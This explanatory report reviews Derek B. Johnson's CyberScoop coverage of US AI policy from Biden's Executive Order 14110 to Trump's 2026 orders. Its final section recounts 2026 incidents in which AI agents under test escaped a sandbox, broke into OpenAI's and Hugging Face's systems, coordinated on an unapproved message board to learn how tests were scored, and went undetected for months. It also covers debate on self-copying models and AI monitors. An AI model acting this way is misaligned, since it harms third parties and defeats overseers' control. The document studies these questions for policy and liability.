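# Derek B. Johnson's reporting on federal AI policy from Biden's executive order to Trump's

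## Who Derek B. Johnson is and which federal policies he covered

Derek B. Johnson is a reporter at CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, who has covered how the US government handles the security risks of AI under Presidents Joe Biden and Donald Trump. Much of the policy he writes about rests on executive orders, which are a president's written instructions to federal agencies. A president can issue one without a vote in Congress, and a later president can revoke it the same way. Biden signed the main AI order, Executive Order 14110, on October 30, 2023. Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office. His administration has since issued its own orders, plans and memoranda, some of which continue work that began under Biden.

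### Career and byline

Johnson studied journalism at Hofstra University and public policy at George Mason University. He freelanced as a technology journalist, then joined Federal Computer Week (FCW), a trade publication on government technology, where he covered federal IT policy and cybersecurity. He then spent about three years at SC Media, whose staff page, *Derek B. Johnson*, lists him as senior editor and reporter. On January 8, 2024, Roush (2024) announced in *CyberScoop News hires Johnson as a reporter* that CyberScoop had hired him. His beat there includes cybersecurity, elections and the federal government, according to CyberScoop's *Derek B. Johnson*.

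Johnson was still at SC Media when Biden signed the order, so other people wrote the stories CyberScoop ran about it in October 2023. His coverage for the site began when agencies were already carrying out the order.

CyberScoop lists Johnson as a reporter, and a news report differs from a column. Some sentences in a news story state facts in the reporter's own voice, such as the date of an order or a deadline it sets, and readers can check those against the document. Other sentences report what an official, a company or a critic claims. Johnson's recent story *All the security risks Anthropic is worried about before its IPO* covers a public filing in which Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, acknowledged serious risks ahead of its first sale of shares to the public. The story is good evidence of what Anthropic disclosed, but not that Johnson shares the worry. His choice of subjects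 and sources shapes the impression a story leaves, but inferring his political position from those choices is guesswork. Below, "Johnson wrote" introduces a statement in his own voice, a claim by someone he quotes carries that person's name, and an article counts as his work only if it has his byline.

### Executive Order 14110

The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) covered topics from civil rights to the recruitment of foreign AI talent. Its security provisions are mostly in section 4, and the most forceful of them relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defence. Biden used that law to direct the Commerce Department to require certain AI developers to report to the government.

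The duty applied to companies developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". This is roughly what the industry calls a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. To meet the definition, a model had to be trained on broad data, have at least tens of billions of parameters, and be useful across many contexts. It also had to show, or be easy to modify to show, high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities automatically, and evading human control through deception.

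Such a company had to report its training plans and how it protected the training process from sophisticated attackers. It also had to report who held the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its outputs, and how it guarded them against theft. It had to share the results of its red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. Owners of very large computing clusters had to disclose their clusters' location and computing power. None of these reporting clauses required a company to get permission before releasing a model.

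Whether a model is dangerous is hard to know before someone tests it, so the order also set a trigger that a developer could calculate in advance. Until the Commerce Department wrote a better rule, reporting applied to any model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. A machine doing a trillion operations a second would need about 3.2 million years to get there. The order's own mark for a large cluster was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second, and the sum is then

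10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days.

Real clusters run below their theoretical maximum, and at 40 percent of it the same training run would take about 29 days. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23 operations, which the same cluster could pass in 17 minutes at full speed. Any such threshold measures the computation used in training rather than the model's abilities, so a developer who finds a more efficient way to train can build a dangerous model and stay under it.

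Biden assigned the testing guidance to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards that are mostly voluntary for companies. NIST had 270 days to produce guidelines for red-teaming and companion documents on generative AI for its existing frameworks on AI risk and secure software development. The guidance was voluntary, but under the reporting duty companies would have to disclose how their models did in tests based on it. Until the guidance existed, companies had to report only tests they had already chosen to run, on matters such as biological weapons, software exploits and a model's ability to copy itself.

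The order required the agencies that oversee critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, to assess how AI might make those systems more vulnerable to breakdowns, physical attacks and cyberattacks. They had to do this within 90 days and at least once a year after that. They had to send the assessments to the Secretary of Homeland Security and coordinate on risks that cut across sectors with the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the department's civilian cyber defence agency. Homeland Security then had to work NIST's risk framework into safety guidelines for infrastructure owners. The order also directed White House officials to coordinate steps toward making all or part of those guidelines mandatory. Biden also ordered pilot projects that would use AI to find and fix vulnerabilities in government software.

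### The 2024 rules for agencies' own AI

The order also covered the government's own use of AI and left the details to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office whose memoranda tell agencies how they may use and buy AI. On March 28, 2024, OMB issued memorandum M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*. It required every agency to name a chief AI officer within 60 days and most agencies to publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses.

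The strictest rules covered "safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" AI, meaning systems whose output serves as a principal basis for a decision or action that affects people's safety or rights. Before using one, an agency had to complete three steps:

1. write an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, its expected benefit, its risks and the quality of its data;
2. test the system under conditions close to those of real use;
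3. have someone who had not worked on the system's development review the results.

Agencies then had to monitor the system and defend it against attacks specific to AI. An agency that had not met the requirements by December 1, 2024, had to stop using the system until it did.

If a benefits agency relied on AI to decide which claims were fraudulent, it would also have had to check whether the system performed worse for some demographic groups, consult affected communities, tell people when the AI had led to a decision against them, and offer human review on appeal. These requirements would have applied because the system affects rights. The agency would not have had to let claimants opt out, because OMB exempted fraud detection from that rule.

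A chief AI officer could waive a requirement in writing if meeting it would raise the overall risk or "create an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", and OMB could grant an extension of up to a year. The intelligence agencies were exempt from the minimum practices, and the memorandum did not cover AI in national security systems. In October 2024, OMB issued M-24-18, a memorandum on buying AI.

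### Revocation and replacement

The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which Trump signed on January 20, 2025, revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda. Executive Order 14110 took up one line of the list, as item (ggg). Executive Order 14148 also directed White House officials to review whatever agencies had done under the revoked orders.

How much ended that day is debatable. Frazier (2025), in *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order*, wrote that the rescission reversed measures including the testing of frontier models and the reporting requirements on large AI labs. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order*, published four days after the revocation, judged that the repeal itself had "little substantive impact" because agencies had essentially finished the tasks Biden set them. That description fits one-off tasks, such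 as writing a guideline by a deadline, but fits recurring ones less well. Biden wanted developers' reports "on an ongoing basis" and infrastructure assessments every year, and the revocation ended the presidential instruction to continue them.

The work agencies had already produced remained after Trump revoked the order, as Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* also notes. OMB's two memoranda stayed in force for the time being. So did two orders that Biden had signed in January 2025, as the law firm Wiley told clients in *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration’s AI EO* (2025). Executive Order 14144 dealt with cybersecurity and included research on securing AI systems. Executive Order 14141 concerned data centers, and Trump revoked it on July 23, 2025, according to the notes in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*.

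Trump issued the replacement, Executive Order 14179, on January 23. Published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), it is barely two pages long and contains no security requirements for developers. It made "global AI dominance" the goal of federal policy and gave Trump's advisers 180 days to write an action plan. It also required them to immediately review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and required agencies to suspend, revise or rescind anything that hindered the new goal. OMB had 60 days to revise its two memoranda.

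The order did not mention the AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department body that worked with companies to test their models, and the Council on Foreign Relations noted that the institute's future was unsettled. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the testing process began under the Biden administration and continues at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has voluntary agreements with major developers to evaluate models before release. The government now relies on these agreements for work that Biden had partly assigned to a legal duty to report.

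### The 2025 memoranda

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) published its revisions on April 3, 2025, ten days late. The first, M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, formally rescinded M-24-10 but kept much of its structure under a new name.

| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Systems under the strictest rules | "Safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" AI | A single category, "high-impact" AI |
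| Time to comply | Until December 1, 2024 | 365 days |
| Testing and impact assessment before use | Yes | Yes, with an exemption for limited pilots |
| Independent review | A separate step | Part of the impact assessment |
| Human review and appeal | For rights-impacting AI, where practicable | For all high-impact AI, when appropriate |
| Check for worse performance across demographic groups | For rights-impacting AI | Not a minimum practice |
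| Notice to people after an adverse AI decision | For rights-impacting AI | Not a minimum practice |
| Choice of a human instead of the AI | For rights-impacting AI, where practicable | Only in pilots, when possible |
| Chief AI officers, public inventories, waivers | Yes | Yes |

Brookings saw continuity in the new memoranda. The Federation of American Scientists also found similar elements in the two versions, but considered the newer one more flexible and more dependent on each agency. The texts support Brookings's reading on the testing of systems and the officials in charge of it, but the people affected by those systems lost protections. A claimant whom the benefits agency's AI has flagged for fraud can still appeal under M-25-21, but no minimum practice requires the agency to say that an AI was involved, and a claimant who does not know that has less reason to ask for a human review.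 (Other laws may still require notice of the denial itself.) Some attention to discrimination remains, since the impact assessment must describe any planned measures against it.

OMB also changed who decides whether a risk is worth taking. In 2024 it told agencies not to use a system unless its benefits meaningfully outweighed its risks. The 2025 text has no such test. It requires the person who accepts the risk to sign, and it requires agencies to let trained and accountable officials make that decision at the lowest appropriate level.

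The second memorandum, M-25-22, replaced M-24-18 on purchasing. Under this memorandum, the Office of Management and Budget's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), agencies should buy American AI as far as the law allows and avoid contracts that tie them to one vendor. Contracts should also permanently bar vendors from training public or commercial AI on non-public government data without the agency's explicit consent. M-24-10 had listed that last protection as something agencies "should consider".

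The later federal steps that form the background to Johnson's reporting are these:

- July 23, 2025: the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, the list of policy recommendations that Executive Order 14179 had called for.
- December 2025: Trump issued a further order, the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).
- June 2, 2026: Trump signed an order on AI innovation and security. It set up a voluntary review of new models and ruled out reading that review as a mandatory licensing scheme, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). It also gave cybersecurity tasks to CISA and the Treasury, as ANSI's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026) notes.
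- September 2026: another executive order on AI and an accord with the industry.

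## What he found in the government's own documents

Johnson's most detailed reading of a policy text is CyberScoop's *Trump AI plan pushes critical infrastructure to use AI for cyber defense*, published on July 23, 2025, the same day as the AI Action Plan. An index page at CyberScoop confirms the byline. Most of the story quotes or paraphrases the plan, so readers can check it against the full text in *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. The plan has three pillars, covering innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Each section within a pillar opens with a paragraph or two of argument and assigns work only in the list of "recommended policy actions" that follows, often with a lead agency.

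### The plan's security provisions

Johnson led with the use of AI to defend critical infrastructure. He wrote that the plan calls for owners, "particularly those with 'limited financial resources'", to deploy AI tools. In the plan, "limited financial resources" describes many infrastructure owners and does not single out the poorer ones. The AGORA text then calls AI systems "excellent defensive tools" and predicts that operators who keep adopting them can stay ahead of new threats. The three actions listed underneath would create a centre for sharing threat information, have the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) write guidance on AI-specific vulnerabilities, and tell companies about the AI vulnerabilities that agencies know of. None of them would give a utility such a tool, so "pushes", in the headline, is a strong word for what amounts to encouragement. Cybersecurity Dive, another trade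 outlet, stressed a different part of the passage, about helping operators protect their own AI systems from hackers. That is closer to what the listed actions would do.

Johnson next covered "secure by design", the principle that a product's maker should build security into it instead of leaving it to the customer. He explained that AI needs this because language models write code quickly but leave large security holes in it, and because attackers can take the models over through prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that the model reads) or data poisoning (tampering with the data it learns from). He accurately quoted the plan's main sentence on the subject, which calls for secure-by-design systems in all "safety-critical or homeland security applications", with instruments that detect changes in performance and warn of attacks.

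He also wrote that the administration was building on a CISA initiative from the Biden years, in which technology companies made voluntary security commitments. Some people praised that initiative, and others, in Johnson's paraphrase, thought it "a pinky promise from tech companies in lieu of regulation". Johnson made the link to CISA himself, since the plan's section on secure-by-design AI does not mention the initiative. Both actions in that section concern the government's own AI. The Defense Department would refine its frameworks for responsible and generative AI, and the Director of National Intelligence would publish a standard on AI assurance for the intelligence agencies. Johnson reported a call for "industry adoption" of secure design, but the section does not assign any agency to bring it about.

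The threat-sharing centre would be an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or AI-ISAC. Many industries already have an ISAC, through which companies warn one another about attacks. If someone found a way to corrupt a model that several power companies use, the first company to notice could alert the rest. Johnson correctly reported that DHS would lead the centre, but left out its two partners, the Office of the National Cyber Director at the White House and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the testing body at NIST.

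Progress on the centre has been slow. Its latest confirmed status dates from February 3, 2026, when Tim Starks reported for CyberScoop that Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, had discussed plans for developing it. In June 2026 Trump created a similar entity within the Treasury, which would help coordinate the patching of software vulnerabilities, according to IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. It is unclear how the two would divide the work.

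On incident response, Johnson reported that NIST would work with industry to add AI to response plans, and that CISA would change its guidance so that agencies' chief AI officers join discussions during an incident. The plan supports this, except that Johnson called the CISA documents "existing industry guidance". They are playbooks for federal agencies, and the AGORA text directs agencies to update their own versions to match. The change would also require agencies' chief information security officers to consult privacy officials and CAISI. This is one of the more concrete items in the plan because anyone can later check the playbooks for the new requirement.

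### The gaps Johnson named

Johnson pointed out that the administration had not explained which systems or entities count as "safety-critical" or as "homeland security applications". The plan's cybersecurity sections use the phrase once and do not define it. A water utility could not tell from the plan whether the software that schedules its repairs has to be secure by design, or only the software that controls its pumps. OMB had defined "high-impact" AI for agencies' own use that April, but the plan does not apply that definition here.

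He also wrote that the plan "proposes no new spending for the endeavor" and does not explain how utilities with little money would buy and maintain AI defences. The cybersecurity sections contain no funding. Johnson described other sections as "replete with mentions" of plans to limit federal AI money for states that regulate more heavily, which overstates the text. In the AGORA copy, the proposal is in the opening section on regulation, where OMB would have agencies limit funding if a state's rules might make it less effective. The same section accepts that states may pass "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation". Grace Gedye, an AI policy analyst at Consumer Reports, said in the story that it was unclear which state laws would count as "burdensome", and the plan offers no test for that.

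The funding gap has since narrowed somewhat. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the order of June 2, 2026 requires CISA to make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get AI security tools. Access is only part of what Johnson had asked about, because a small utility also needs money and staff to run the tools.

His doubt about staff rested on his view of what AI could do. In July 2025 he wrote, without citing anyone, that AI defensive systems were "not currently capable of autonomous cybersecurity work without significant human expertise and direction". That view has dated, as his interviews with users of newer models a year later show in CyberScoop's *Where's the Trump administration line on AI regulation?* Eyal Webber Zvik of Cato Networks, a network security company, said the company used OpenAI's models to scan its entire codebase, find bugs that humans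 had missed and rank them for repair. John Hopper of SpecterOps, an identity security company, said his firm tracks how long an agent can work before it drifts off task or fails, because longer runs let one operator supervise more agents.

Cost was still a problem for some users. Eran Kinsbruner of the software security firm Checkmarx told Johnson that one scan nearly used up his allowance of tokens (the units of text AI companies charge for) in 26 minutes and produced only a threat model. The 2025 remark no longer describes the leading tools, but the worry about who pays for them still applies.

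Johnson's last objection was that the administration's stance against regulation could weaken its own efforts to get companies to build safer AI. This is his prediction, and the plan's text cannot confirm or refute it. The argument has some force, since a government that has ruled out mandates has less leverage when it asks companies to spend money on security. But a government that dislikes regulation can still want secure AI for its own reasons. Amit Elazari, who runs the policy intelligence company OpenPolicy, had told Johnson for CyberScoop's *In Paris, U.S. signals shift from AI safety to deregulation* (2025) that security protections could have a role where they fitted Trump's wider aims, such as preventing the theft of intellectual property and serving national security.

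### Reactions to the plan

The story quotes Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, who called the difference between Trump's and Biden's approaches "night and day" and said Biden's administration had tried to "command and control" the sector. "Command and control" exaggerates what Executive Order 14110 did. The order required reports from some developers but did not require permission to release a model. The story also quotes Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, who welcomed the plan's "increased focus on the security of AI systems" but found it "highly unbalanced" because it promoted the technology and largely failed to address how it could harm people.

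Gedye's other comment concerned the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency. Johnson reported that the plan calls for a review of all the agency's investigations, orders, consent decrees and injunctions to ensure that they do not "burden AI innovation". Gedye said this language could give developers "free rein" to create harmful products. The AGORA text is narrower than Johnson's paraphrase. It covers only investigations that began under the previous administration, and it targets orders that "unduly" burden innovation, a word Johnson left out. Gedye's reading is still possible, since nobody has defined "unduly", but Johnson's readers could not see how much the missing qualifiers weaken it.

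Daniel Bardenstein, a former CISA official, objected to the plan's structure. He asked, "Where's the dedicated pillar for security and trust?" and called the omission "a fundamental blind spot". R Street Institute's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan* took nearly the opposite view, that the plan makes cybersecurity a foundation for everything else. It cited the AI-ISAC, the secure-by-design measures, and the exclusion of foreign adversaries' hardware and software from AI infrastructure.

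The table of contents partly supports Bardenstein. The third pillar has "Security" in its title but deals with foreign policy, and the three cybersecurity sections come under infrastructure, after permits, power supply and data centers. But R Street's list is accurate, and a security measure can work without its own pillar. It matters more whom the measures protect. The plan offers a good deal to the military, the intelligence agencies and infrastructure operators, but much less to an ordinary customer who buys an insecure AI product. Bardenstein's complaint, which also covered privacy and misuse by industry, is strongest on this point.

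### Vance's speech in Paris

To explain where the plan came from, Johnson pointed to a speech Vice President JD Vance gave at an AI summit in Paris on February 11, 2025, and wrote that the plan "broadly mirrors" the principles in it. Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), supports the comparison. Vance made four points: American AI should remain the world's standard, excessive regulation could kill the industry, AI must be free of ideological bias, and AI policy should favour workers. The plan has a section on each, from exporting American AI to retraining workers.

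One of his quotations from the speech is misleading. Johnson writes that Vance began by declining to talk about AI safety and then compared the field to keeping adults from opinions that a government considers misinformation. Vance did open that way, but he made the remark about misinformation about five minutes later, while criticising the European Union's Digital Services Act, a law on online content. In the Roll Call transcript, he is contrasting the protection of children from predators with the policing of what adults read.

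Johnson's February report quoted the line more fully than his July story did, including the words about children. But it did not mention the European law, and it presented the remark as a sign of how low safety ranked for Vance. Johnson's general point about Vance's attitude holds, but the quotation he chose does not support it. Vance also said that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety", which would have been better evidence. The July story also left out the speech's security pledge, in which Vance promised to protect American AI and chips from theft and misuse.

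### The order of June 2026

Less than a year after the plan, the administration was preparing to test frontier models before their release. Johnson called this "a stark pivot" in his May 21, 2026 CyberScoop story, *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*. Hours before the planned announcement of the signing, Trump told reporters that he had postponed the order "because I didn't like certain aspects of it", and he mentioned the risk to American companies competing with China.

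Johnson had learned of the draft's contents from "multiple sources", including a former federal official who had seen it. They described a voluntary arrangement that would let the government study new models for 90 days before public release. The National Security Agency (NSA) would run classified evaluations, the Treasury would organise information sharing with infrastructure operators, and NIST and other agencies would help define which models were covered.

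The text soon leaked, and Gizmodo reported from a copy that companies could voluntarily give the government access for up to 90 days before wider release. Johnson's sources were right on both main points, although 90 days was the maximum and not a fixed period. The draft also said that nothing in it authorised mandatory licensing of new models.

Trump signed the order on June 2. The final text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets a maximum window of 30 days before a developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", organisations that get early access to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The public release could come later. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) missed this distinction, describing the window as up to 30 days before public release. Axios also noted that the order gives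 no role to CAISI, which already did such testing.

CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* covered the signing, but Johnson's authorship of that story is unconfirmed. It described the order as "significantly pared-back" from the draft. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, judged the signed text "nearly identical" to the version Politico published on May 22. The wording supports Pompilio, since the order was voluntary and ruled out licensing in both versions. But cutting the window from 90 days to 30 removed two thirds of the time testers could have, which mattered to the industry. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the change "a game changer" because it would let companies comply without delaying their releases. A source told Axios, for *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), that Sacks had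 secured both the shorter window and the voluntary framework while others pushed to make it mandatory.

The order mostly extended existing cooperation with AI companies to more agencies. Johnson had written in May that it would partly formalise cooperation that already existed, and CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* reached the same conclusion. Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic were already among the companies with CAISI agreements.

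### The DeepSeek ban

The government was stricter with DeepSeek, a Chinese company. On October 19, Johnson (2026) reported in *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* on a notice due to appear in the Federal Register the next day. Under a 2018 law on federal supply chain security, DHS had ordered civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove any they already had. To request an exception, an agency must apply 60 days in advance and give a "compelling justification", such as a critical function that it could not otherwise perform.

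Johnson kept the government's claims separate from his own assessment. In a letter, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin wrote that DeepSeek's models stored data on servers in China, where the law gives the government wide powers to obtain it, and that users' prompts might carry sensitive data there. Johnson observed that some of these dangers were specific to a Chinese company, but that the concerns about privacy and mass data collection could also apply to American models. The concern about servers also depends on who runs the model. An agency could run DeepSeek's published weights on its own machines without sending any prompts to China, but the order bans DeepSeek's products in general.

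The story's one probable error is its date for Mullin's order, June 26. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), citing the copy printed with the notice, gives the original release date as July 24, as does EconoTimes' *DHS Orders DeepSeek Removal From Federal Civilian Agency Systems* (2026). Johnson's inference that the ban had been in place for months holds on either date, since July 24 was 87 days before his story. Bot Mutiny also reported, as Johnson did not, that the order covers other companies' products developed using DeepSeek's technology and exempts national security systems.

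### How far the documents go

In the articles with a confirmed byline, Johnson has written little about Executive Order 14110 itself, OMB's memoranda or NIST's AI standards. He mentions them as background in stories about other subjects, as when he noted in July 2026 that Trump "threw out Biden-era regulations".

His document stories are most useful for showing what a text promises, what it lacks and what changed between versions. Readers could confirm from the documents, without trusting a source, that the plan left "safety-critical" undefined and that 90 days had become 30. The stories are less useful for learning whether agencies follow the text. The DeepSeek notice orders agencies to remove the company's products but doesn't show how many agencies had any. FedScoop's *Federal workers rarely seek DeepSeek, but it’s happened*, written before the ban, had found little interest and one attempt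 from the Department of Agriculture to reach the service. Agencies may find it harder to trace DeepSeek's technology inside other companies' products.

Government documents also do not always show what the government will do next. The June order disclaimed any mandatory licensing of new models. Johnson reported for CyberScoop that by July the administration had suddenly imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

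## What officials and experts told him about oversight and liability

Also in July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. An AI agent is a model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running code or using websites. Johnson uses "agentic hacks" to mean break-ins that agents carry out without a person telling them to. He asked security specialists, lawyers, members of Congress and former officials about who should be held responsible for them.

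### The hacks of summer 2026

OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack. It ran the tests in a sandbox, an environment meant to keep the agents off the internet, and switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents got out of the sandbox and broke into OpenAI's own research systems and Hugging Face's. OpenAI said this was an unintended side effect of the models' attempts to solve the tests.

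METR, an outside organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, investigated the attack. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the agents coordinated the attack over several days on an unapproved message board, and that their main motive seemed to be learning how OpenAI scored the test. About 700 agents took part, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026).

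Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had also entered other organisations' systems, and Britain's AI Security Institute reported an incident of its own on August 4. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler pointed out that all three disclosures concerned evaluations with reduced safeguards or permissive conditions, not products in ordinary commercial use.

Much of what the public knows about the Hugging Face break-in came through OpenAI. The investigators spent six days there at the company's invitation. As Johnson reported in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (2026), METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress that nondisclosure agreements let researchers publish some findings, such as those on catastrophic risks, but restrict what they can say about the rest.

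### The argument over catastrophe

In *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, published on September 17, Johnson (2026) contrasted two warnings with replies from security specialists. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over safety concerns, told CBS News that people could not switch off a frontier model after its release because it would copy itself to thousands of other computers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had written that a swarm of agents like the one at Hugging Face could build a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, capable of "taking over the entire internet" within 6 to 12 months.

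Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade, a vice president at the security company SentinelOne, took the hacks seriously but thought people were using them as "an excuse for these AI doomer arguments". He objected to arguments that go from hacking everything to controlling everything to killing everyone. Each step does need its own argument, since an agent that breaks into a utility's billing system doesn't yet control its power stations.

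Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said Amodei's botnet scenario "is not a credible warning". He complained that Amodei had not explained how the agents would exploit so many systems, how the botnet would survive, or how it would escape law enforcement. Amodei had given a date as well as a danger, and a forecast that specific should explain how the events would happen, although the lack of an explanation doesn't prove that they can't.

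Matt Tait, formerly of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, answered Coxon's point about copying. He wrote that Anthropic's best models need machines that "are functionally supercomputers", and because those exist essentially only in data centres, there is "a zero chance" of a model extracting itself and running in the wild. A hypothetical model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would fill a terabyte of memory, and a home computer with 32 gigabytes could hold about 3 percent of it. At least 32 such computers would have to share the model and exchange intermediate results over the internet for every word they produced, which would be very slow.

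Tait makes a strong case that a model couldn't spread across ordinary computers today, but it doesn't justify "zero". Other companies own data centres with suitable machines, and some rent them out, so a model might run there if it could get an account or break in. Ordinary computers may also become able to run such models. A writer for Lawfare, a site on law and national security, argued that governments should prepare for a world in which everyone can run a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a desktop computer.

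A model also doesn't have to copy itself to do damage, because agents can attack other people's systems while running on their own company's machines. The company can then shut them down if it notices the attacks. By mid-October, Johnson was reporting revelations that hundreds and possibly "tens of thousands" of incidents may have gone on for months without OpenAI's staff detecting them.

### Whether known controls are enough

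Matt Hartman, a former senior official at CISA, said in Johnson's September article that companies could monitor their agents, limit their permissions, detect unusual behaviour and build stronger safeguards. He accepted that this would mean losing some capability and speed. The evidence from the summer mostly supports him. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, blamed faulty test environments and wrote that years-old security standards could have prevented the failures. Joshua Saxe, until recently Meta's technical lead for AI security, discussed a "grad student lab" security culture inside frontier labs in ChinaTalk's *cyber apocalypse now*.

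That basic security would have prevented one incident doesn't show that it will prevent the next. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) took a position between the security specialists and the people who fear a catastrophe. They agreed that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in and that OpenAI had not taken adequate precautions. But they denied that controlling agents is "a solved problem". They argued that control can keep up with more capable agents only if companies invest in research, turn existing techniques into usable tools, and change their organisations so that people use those tools.

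Painter's testimony gives one reason to doubt that the problem is as familiar as Hartman made it sound. Companies run so many agents, so fast, that they rely on other AI systems to watch them, so following Hartman's advice to monitor agents largely means trusting one AI system to catch another. Potential victims also have trouble applying known fixes. Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds wrote in November that testing and installing patches can take weeks or months, according to *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems* (Greig and Smalley, 2026).

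Many AI safety researchers consider the risk greater than either Johnson's sources or Kapoor and Narayanan do. In Kapoor and Narayanan's summary, these researchers expect alignment (getting a model to pursue the aims its makers intend) to become harder as agents learn to reason covertly, making incidents more common and more damaging. A company with good monitoring might then still miss an attack. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the evaluation group Apollo Research, wanted Congress to guard against part of this problem and recommended preserving agents' chain of thought, the written reasoning that investigators can read afterwards, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

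Kapoor and Narayanan were somewhat reassured that the agents' behaviour came to light while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces. But those traces help only if somebody looks for them, and the reports of undetected incidents at OpenAI suggest that nobody did for months. Kapoor and Narayanan also admitted that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

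The dispute is therefore mostly about future models. The security specialists have the better evidence about incidents that have already happened, but that evidence is a much weaker guide to agents that are better at concealment. Johnson's headline says only that disaster is "not inevitable", and someone who wants AI development to slow down can accept that.

Johnson's article describes a "glaring absence" of oversight from federal regulators and of truly independent review. It reports that former government security leaders saw the hacks as a failure by regulators as well as by industry.

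### Why the hacking law fits badly

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main US federal law against hacking. Many security professionals have long criticised it as too broad, but it may be too narrow for hacks by AI agents, as Johnson explained in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (October 2, 2026). Prosecutors have to show that someone knowingly or intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. Johnson quotes a requirement that they be ready to prove the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. He attributes the quote to "the law", but his link leads to the Justice Department's manual for prosecutors. The department could rewrite that without Congress, although the statute would still require knowledge or intent.

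Johnson wrote that nobody at OpenAI, Anthropic or any other frontier developer had "directed, asked or even suggested" the break-ins. He did not qualify this claim, although much of the evidence for it comes from the companies themselves. In December he limited it to "many of the reported cases", which is safer. OpenAI had set its agents hacking tasks in a test, but intending them to attack a test target is different from intending them to attack Hugging Face.

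Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee on September 30 that if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the OpenAI incident, the result "would read like a criminal indictment". The substitution matters legally because US courts can attribute an employee's criminal intent to the employer, but the law does not recognise intent in software. Ohm was not saying that OpenAI had committed a crime. Roll Call reported that he also warned that the need to prove intent, a standard written for human perpetrators, could limit the use of hacking laws.

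Leonard Bailey, who once headed the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit for computer crime, told Johnson that he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge" under the current statute. He also doubted that amending it would help, because such laws are supposed to be "technology neutral", meaning they apply the same way whatever tool the offender uses.

Elimu Kajunju, a technology lawyer at Rimon Law, disagreed. He argued that an organisation can plead ignorance only the first time, because after several incidents everybody knows what the agents can do. Suppose a company runs a hacking test and its agents break into a stranger's server. Nobody asked for this or had reason to expect it, and a prosecutor would struggle to name a person who knew about the access. The company then has two more incidents, investigates both, and runs the same test again with the same safeguards off. When the agents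 break into a fourth victim's server, the company's managers can hardly claim they didn't expect it.

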